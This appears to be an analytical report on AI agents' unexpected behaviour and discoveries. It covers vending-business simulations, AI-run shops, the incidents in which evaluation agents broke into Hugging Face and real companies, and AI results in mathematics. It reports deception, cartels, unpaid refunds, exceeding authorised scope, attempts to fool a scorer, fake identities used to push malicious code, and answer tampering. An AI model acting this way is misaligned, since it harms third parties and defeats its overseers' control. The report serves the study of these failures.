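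Andon Labs also reported that Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers about exclusivity, and that it promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay. In the Arena version, where several models run machines at the same location, Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.6 organised a cartel. According to Claude World, the agreed prices were $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. When GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22% to 75%.

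Later Claude models varied. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and had dropped the other tactics. It also made less money, perhaps because it was more honest. Andon Labs points to another possible cause. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many tokens on reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often.

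The deception returned in the next model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how the model invented a rival quote to bargain with a supplier, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate his prices. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. In a separate Arena round, it came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with $7,400. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 broke agreements with its rivals too, according to TechRepublic. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had just described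 Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models.

None of these tactics would surprise an economist. The agents made explicit deals by email, as human cartels do, whereas the simple pricing programs in earlier studies kept prices high without communicating. But an owner might not expect this from software that runs a vending machine, so it can count as an unexpected solution in the weak sense.

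The set-up also encouraged the dishonesty. Claude World reports that the agent's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, which resembles the wording that made models edit the board in tic-tac-toe. The score counts only money, so a refund the agent never pays leaves it higher. It is unclear how much the dishonesty contributed to the profits. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of the same kind, makes the general point that it is hard to tell from final results alone why an agent succeeded.

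### Claude's shop in the lunchroom

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried the business for real, giving Claude Sonnet 3.7 a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which they called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and played the wholesaler. Under the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the agent's task was to generate profits, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

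Claudius lost money. Anthropic reports that a customer offered it $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a fridge where employees could take the same drink for free. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than they had cost. On 1 April it claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

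Customers quickly found that they could talk Claudius into giving them discount codes, which they then used to argue for lower prices on other things. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the 25% employee discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched the agent, Claudius, to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and gave it better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to machines in San Francisco, New York and London. One of the most useful changes was a routine check of costs and delivery times, which Claudius had to make before quoting a price.

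A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the agent tripled refunds and doubled store credit. It refused over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many.

Staff kept finding new ways to trick the agents. One persuaded Claudius that a colleague called Mihir had won an election to run the business. Another proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents favored the deal until someone told them about a 1958 law banning trading in onion futures. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked the agent running their own machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

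In the shop, people found most of the unexpected solutions, and the loopholes they exploited were in the agent's behavior. The better business ideas also tended to come from customers. For example, an employee suggested taking advance orders for unusual items, and Claudius turned this into a "Custom Concierge" service.

### A boutique and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique run by Luna, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees to manage.

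Luna found contractors, chose the stock and interviewed applicants, but did not schedule anyone to work on the opening day. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna did not tell applicants at the start that their boss would be an AI. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that Luna kept ordering candles and that scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. Luna also bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and made the unexpected but not very clever decision to sell them in the shop.

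In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten its own lateness policy and that someone had to remind it.

By September the shop was losing money fast. The rent may be part of the reason. One employee working eight hours a day for 30 days at $23 an hour would cost about $5,500 a month, or $13,000 with the rent. If Luna made $14 on each of its $28 mugs, it would have to sell about 31 a day to cover that. The founders had said they didn't expect the shop to be lucrative.

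A Stockholm café managed by another Andon Labs agent, Mona, had a better start. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes its first two weeks. However, early sales are weak evidence of good management, because a café with an AI manager attracts curious visitors.

### When real people can answer back

In the simulations, the most profitable agents deceived suppliers and customers, whereas in the real shops customers deceived the agent. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made Claudius behave like a friend who wants to be nice. The models and instructions also differed, so these results don't establish that contact with real people makes agents gentler or less cunning. The cartels came from Opus 4.6 and later, mostly larger models, while Sonnet models ran the lunchroom shop and the boutique. Claudius was told to generate profits, but not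 to do whatever it took.

Agents lose one advantage outside a simulation, because real people can check their claims and complain. A simulated supplier may accept an invented quote every time, but a real one can phone the rival it supposedly came from. A real customer who never receives a refund can complain to a bank. Anthropic's employees also had months to look for weaknesses in Claudius and could share what they found.

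People also stopped plans before they did any harm. One colleague mentioned the onion law. Another pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire a security guard, and that its offer of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage. In the second phase, Claudius still needed a person to pay for its purchases. These checks make the shops safer, but also make them a poor test of what an agent would do alone.

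The number of attempts differs too. Qwen3 could write 60 plans for getting round a drug law at no risk to anyone, and Vending-Bench 2 repeats the whole year five times, but Luna had only one opening day. Andon Labs could isolate the effect of real people by giving one of its newer models the same instructions in the simulation and in a real shop, with customers who don't know they are part of an experiment. That would raise ethical problems if the model began to lie about refunds.

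## Incidents in which agents reached live systems

The operators of the shop agents wanted them to deal with real people, but other agents have reached people and computers that their operators never meant them to. These cases are the most direct evidence about general systems in the real world, but they are case reports, mostly from the organisations that ran the agents.

### GPT-4's lie and ROME's mining

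The best-known early case, which is weaker than it sounds, comes from OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4. The card describes a test by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and replied that it had a vision impairment.

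Many people retold this as a story about an AI that decided to hire a human. Melanie Mitchell later read the testers' fuller account and found that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for GPT-4, which came up with only the lie on its own. In cases like this, it matters who proposed each step.

Little detail is available about the next case, which involves ROME, an agent that a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained by reinforcement learning to carry out tasks on a computer. According to the team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), a firewall began to flag suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first treated this as an ordinary security problem. It then compared the times of the alerts with records of ROME's actions and found that the agent, without being instructed to, had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer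 and used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

Mining cryptocurrency on other people's servers is a common crime, so the idea was not new. The mining also may not have been a solution to anything, since the coins would presumably not have helped ROME complete its tasks. The team describes the mining as a side effect of training an agent to use tools, but their account is only a few paragraphs long.

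### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. Each of the test's 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against cyberattacks, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Some of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

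OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, described what they had learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents starting on 7 July. The next day, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in an internal store of software packages, where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent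 and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the flaw. OpenAI's version of the test would have accepted these flags, because it did not check how the agents obtained them. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool this check.

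The agents turned to Hugging Face partly to look for clues about the scorer. They found login credentials that people had left exposed online and used them in combination with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read some internal data. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access to several groups of computers.

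The agents could fail many times and lose almost nothing, and when one succeeded, the others could use its success immediately. This made having many agents much more useful than if each had worked alone.

#### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main goal for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. An AI model classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. OpenAI's report and early press coverage, such as Fortune (2026), put more weight on the search for solutions, but the attack was specification gaming on either account.

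Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

Some of what the agents did is hard to explain as each one trying to maximize its own score. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. Some left programs behind to report on the scorer after their own runs had ended. OpenAI thinks this habit of helping each other came from training that rewarded agents for working together through an official tool. If so, the agents were applying the habit in a setting where nobody wanted it.

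#### Whether they knew it was out of bounds

The agents in these incidents often understood what people meant. One wrote in its reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's systems. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. Steven Pinker argued that a system intelligent enough to be dangerous would also understand what people meant. The incidents support Bensinger's reply that a system can know what its designers want and do something else.

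There were exceptions. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. A similar effect appeared on a small scale in Vaid's experiments, where agents copied a cheat after seeing it work for a teammate.

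OpenAI's review of its training records suggests that the behaviour was partly learned. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a local copy of a social media site, which offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. This is close to the before-and-after comparison that could test Pinker's view, but OpenAI doesn't report whether the model's understanding of its limits also changed.

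In later experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and general instructions that customers get. Zhong and colleagues got a far smaller effect from strict wording in large coding projects. But OpenAI changed more than the wording, and it describes some of this work as preliminary.

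#### Missed warnings

Other incidents led up to the attack. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach, and tried to break through the controls that kept it off the internet. Four days later, an agent that needed a protein database left a note asking other agents to upload it. By late May, agents were using a message board and had reached the internet.

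On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Heavy activity by the agents crashed the software store on 4 July. OpenAI cleaned up the store, closed the gap it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

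Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the intrusion to the agents on 20 July, after agents had also taken control of parts of its own research infrastructure and set off another alert.

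#### How far to trust the accounts

Wijk and colleagues had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although it was one of the two models in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and was too charitable to the agents, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

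Their work did not cover the causes in training. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. So far, only OpenAI has published an answer to the first question.

Hugging Face detected and announced the break-in before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents, so it seems unlikely to have been a stunt to advertise powerful models. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether incidents of this kind were such stunts. One of the investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the break-in a major warning shot.

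### Real companies mistaken for a simulation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Across six of these runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

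The models' task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden flag. They were told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the environments.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
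- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the target was real and stopped.

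Mythos 5 had noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the computers was in 2026. The models in this case mostly misjudged where they were, whereas the agents at Hugging Face knew they were out of scope.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. This is reasonable for most of the activity, since the models had instructions to attack and false information about their surroundings. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, which continued after recognising a real company. Only the newest of the three models stopped on its own. This might be a sign of progress, but Anthropic cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

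### Fake identities and a suspicious maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people online. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

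The most serious series of incidents involved Mythos 5. It proposed a change containing malicious code to a public open-source project, researched the project's maintainers, and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

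One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. As at OpenAI, agents meant to work separately began to cooperate through a public or shared space.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. It cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and describes the evidence as mixed.

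Difficulty was probably a cause here too. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. But in others, the agent went beyond that scope even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

### How often it happened

Most reports of surprising behaviour give no total number of runs. These three at least allow rough estimates.

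| Evaluation | Runs or agents | How many went out of bounds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | Tens of thousands | About 700 | 3.5% or less, if there were at least 20,000 |
| Anthropic's review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The percentages are not comparable, because Anthropic counted only runs in which a model gained access to a real organisation, whereas AISI also counted failed attempts. The runs within an evaluation were also not independent, because some agents found what others had left behind. AISI says most of the 19 actions it counted came from a single line of activity by one agent, so the 21% for Mythos 5 may be a poor guide to what another 43 runs would produce.

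Agents went out of bounds in only a small minority of runs, but a developer that runs a test 100,000 times will see rare behaviour regularly. Most of the agents in OpenAI's figure never found the message board, but the large majority of those already using it joined the attack.

All three sets of runs were security tests with safeguards off, so the agents had been told to break into something. Choosing a real target when the assigned one is out of reach is a smaller step than starting an attack during office work. In AISI's later test, GPT-6 Astra often attacked targets outside its task, but that test has the same limitation, and its whole network was simulated.

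But the earlier incidents at OpenAI weaken this objection. The agent that tried to break through its controls to finish a spreadsheet had no instructions to attack anything, and ROME was not in a security test either. These cases occurred in training, and AISI sees no clear sign of activity like its own incident outside testing. Still, the cases suggest that a blocked task can be enough to make an agent look for a workaround.

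### Old methods in unexpected places

Most of the techniques were familiar to security experts. Anthropic says Claude used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. People have long used fake identities to win the trust of open-source maintainers. The surprise was mainly where the agents used these techniques. The staff who set up the tests had assumed that the agents could not reach real targets, or would not attack them, and had no way to stop an attack as it happened.

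The OpenAI agents discovered previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which the developer had to repair. They also organised themselves in a new way, and OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The agents devised ways to exchange files, assign work, veto one another's plans and, after one accidentally impersonated another, sign messages to prove who had sent them. People already use all of these methods, but nobody had told the agents to use them in this case.

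The agents discovered real flaws, and the software is presumably safer now that its developer knows about them, but the agents used the flaws to avoid the task, so none of this was a valid novel solution. Much of their ingenuity went into their main plan, which was to get past a check they wrongly believed the scorer used. By 13 July they had still not found a general way to do this, and the break-in had revealed nothing that helped.

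The agents were stopped mainly by ordinary security measures. The public registry's automatic checks removed Mythos 5's package, an alert about unusual traffic ended the AISI runs, and Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials. In AISI's most serious case, a person read the proposed code, didn't trust it, and stopped the agent. AISI says several cases were close calls and that stopping them depended on human vigilance. The two organisations that Anthropic reached about its incidents had not noticed anything, so similar intrusions may have gone undetected elsewhere.

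## Discoveries in mathematics, science and software

Unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, some general systems have found unexpected solutions that people wanted. The best evidence comes from mathematics, where people can check an answer without trusting the model or its developer.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

In 2023, Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at DeepMind described FunSearch, which uses a language model to search for mathematical constructions. They applied it to several problems, including the cap set problem, which can be explained with the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, on every feature, they are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no set. The largest has 20 cards, but the problem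 becomes much harder with more features, since eight features give 6,561 cards.

FunSearch repeats a simple loop:

1. The language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes a new one, which gives every card a priority.
2. An evaluator takes the cards in order of priority, keeps each one that doesn't complete a set, and counts the cards it has kept.
3. Programs with high scores go into a store, from which the model gets its next examples.

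With eight features, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 cards. The largest previously known had 496. The result is easy to check because, for any two cards, exactly one other card completes a set. A computer only has to confirm that this card is not in the cap set for each of the 130,816 pairs.

The developers also report that FunSearch tampered with the stored answer, so the same search produced both a discovery and a cheat. This kind of tampering would get past a check that relies on a stored result, but examining the cards themselves would catch it.

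The cap set was new, but people had chosen the problem and the method of building a solution from priorities, and the search went through around a million programs. The search was therefore more like the narrow searches for antennas and circuits than like a general system working alone, although the language model's knowledge of programming made each try more likely to succeed.

### Right, but not new

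It can be harder to tell whether a result is new than whether it is correct. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's reply that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, which found existing papers that Bloom had missed.

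First Proof, a test from February 2026, avoided this problem by using ten research questions whose answers mathematicians had worked out but not published. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that models confidently offered proofs for all ten, but only two passed expert review. In a second round, at least one AI system passed on seven of ten new problems. Judging the 39 submissions in that round took 30 referees, so this kind of checking is hard to repeat for every new model.

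### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out in 2026 that AI developers announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows how often their models succeed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tried to measure the success rate for one group of problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and he considered among the most interesting and difficult on his site. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and no human help.

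The model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The checking software ran in a separate container from the model and accepted only proofs of the exact statement the researchers had written, with no extra axioms. These measures block tricks like FunSearch's tampering and the edited tests in the coding experiments.

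A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five.

| Problem | Question, in rough terms | Astra's answer | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Can a network that is very nearly two-colourable need infinitely many colours? | No, three are enough if it is close enough to two-colourable | 6 of 6 | $47 |
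| 126 | Must the sums of pairs from n numbers involve far more than log n different primes? | Yes, at least about √n | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 1 | If every subset of n whole numbers has a different sum, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2^n? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 548 | Must a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can every fractional growth rate in a certain range occur in a problem about networks? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

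Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems all failed. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing, so the prices in the last column are misleading on their own. At Astra's official success rate of 3%, a solution costs about $10,000.

The scores may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean. An earlier OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May, and the ordinary proof was 18 pages long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mostly because it had to derive a deep result that the ordinary proof could cite.

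#### Were the ideas new?

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best construction people had found reached about 22% of 2^n. Astra proved that the fraction can be made as small as desired if n is large enough. In problem 74, too, the answer was the opposite of what Erdős and his co-authors had suspected.

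The proof for problem 548 is short enough to outline. The conjecture, from 1962, is that any network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points. A tree is a connected network without loops. For example, any network of 100 points and more than 100 links contains every four-point tree.

Astra's proof lists the network's n points in every possible order and counts, over all the lists, how many points are linked to the first one. If the network has m links, the total is 2m(n − 1)!, because each link is counted once in every list that starts with one of its two ends. An inductive argument shows that this total is at most (k − 2)n! if the network is missing some tree with k points. Dividing both by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a network with more links than this contains every tree with k points.

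Adamczewski and Bloom call this proof surprisingly short and elegant. It uses counting and induction, which are among the oldest methods in mathematics, but nobody had combined them this way in more than 60 years of trying. It is a good example of why a new idea is hard to separate from a recombination of old ones. Solving even a famous problem may take only a small, overlooked change to known methods. Astra's proof of problem 571 is harder to classify, because mathematicians have not yet worked out how it relates to the extensive earlier work on the question.

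Bloom says many of the Erdős problems AI had already solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems, and calls their solution a watershed.

The distinction matters less for this report's question than it does for mathematicians, because a short argument that experts overlooked for decades is unexpected even if every step is familiar. Astra is also a general system, and it found these arguments without anyone suggesting an approach.

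### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results followed one fixed procedure, using about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing each on average. Nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to *Scientific American*, as cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

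If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. OpenAI has not published the ones the model failed to solve, though Andrew Sutherland of MIT says it should. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell how hard the full collection was. Some of the questions are so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself.

Three accounts differ on how many results have formal proofs, but in all three it is less than half. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports about a third, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives 42% of the main results. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* gives 300 results, which would be 42% of 722.

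OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Those 17 are about 2% of the total, but the error rate is unknown because nobody could have checked all 722 in that time.

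Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Other mathematicians disagree about the collection's quality. Michael Douglas of Harvard said its publication began a new era. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the texts were rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a person who had proved the release's result related to the Riemann hypothesis would win an instant Fields Medal.

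These opinions may all be right, since they are about different manuscripts. *The Verge*, as cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that researchers had come across nonsensical explanations and results that others had already proved. But the release also solved many of the problems Bloom had picked as difficult. By 29 October, 17 of his 68 had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 12 more than Astra had found in Epoch's own attempts. Since Bloom chose them before the release, they are better evidence than problems OpenAI selected itself.

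### What a formal proof doesn't settle

A computer can confirm that a Lean proof follows from its assumptions. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

In September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, along with a Lean version. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code did not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. In that case the result would stand, but no computer would have checked the argument in the paper.

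A formal proof also doesn't show where its ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on Navier–Stokes themselves, and alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation were true, the proof would still be valid, but it would be weaker evidence that a model can find an unexpected solution on its own.

Some mathematicians think solving problems is the wrong goal. Twenty-five of them signed an open letter, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, that calls solved problems only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. By this standard, a correct proof that nobody can follow resembles specification gaming. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found his favourite problem among those OpenAI had solved and could not understand the paper.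 However, people can sometimes supply the understanding later. Bloom found a more natural way to describe Astra's solution to problem 1 while trying to understand it.

Outsiders can check some later claims more fully than others. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how quickly any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. Most computer scientists believed it, and hundreds of papers rely on it, so a disproof would be a major surprise. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI published the argument and its Lean version, and three specialists agreed to examine them, including two of the people who proposed the hypothesis. But the company withheld a 1,147-page proof about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics while a committee of physicists considered it. That proof remains unconfirmed until others can read it.

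### A disputed enzyme and some very old bugs

The evidence from laboratory science is thinner. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had announced that Claude helped discover a new enzyme system. The *New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

The Copenhagen case is poor evidence that Claude made an independent discovery, even if the biology is right. The group may have supplied the main insight, in which case Claude may have done little more than restate or extend it. Laboratory tests of what an enzyme does can't show who first had the idea. Finding that out would require comparing what the group gave Claude with what Claude produced afterwards.

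Software flaws are easier to confirm. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. The maintainers of both have since released fixes, which is good evidence that the flaws were real.

Both were familiar kinds of programming error that reviewers had missed, so finding them probably took patience and broad knowledge more than a new idea. They still count against the argument that people have already made the easy gains. OpenBSD's developers had strong reasons to look for such flaws, yet one remained in the code for 27 years.

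People also directed the search. Willison (2026) describes a later project in which Anthropic spent $100,000 having Mythos Preview look for weaknesses in cryptography and prompted it not to settle for easy finds. Finding a flaw after such instructions shows that a model can find flaws, but not that it would look for them during ordinary work.

### Why discoveries cluster where checking is cheap

Cap sets, Lean proofs and software flaws are all easy to check reliably. This lets a system try many ideas and discard the failures. The checks can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, so models get more practice at such tasks. There is also a selection effect, because an excellent new treatment suggested by a model won't appear on a list of discoveries if nobody tests it. The concentration of known discoveries in easily checked fields therefore doesn't prove that models have fewer good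 ideas in medicine than in mathematics.

The cost of a confirmed success is roughly:

(cost of producing an idea + cost of checking it) ÷ share of ideas that work

In the Erdős experiment, each idea cost up to $300 to produce and almost nothing to check, and 3% of the ideas worked, so each working idea cost up to $10,000. If each check were instead a $20 million clinical trial, the same success rate would bring the cost per working idea to about $670 million. Producing ideas more cheaply would hardly reduce that cost, but a higher success rate would reduce it a lot.

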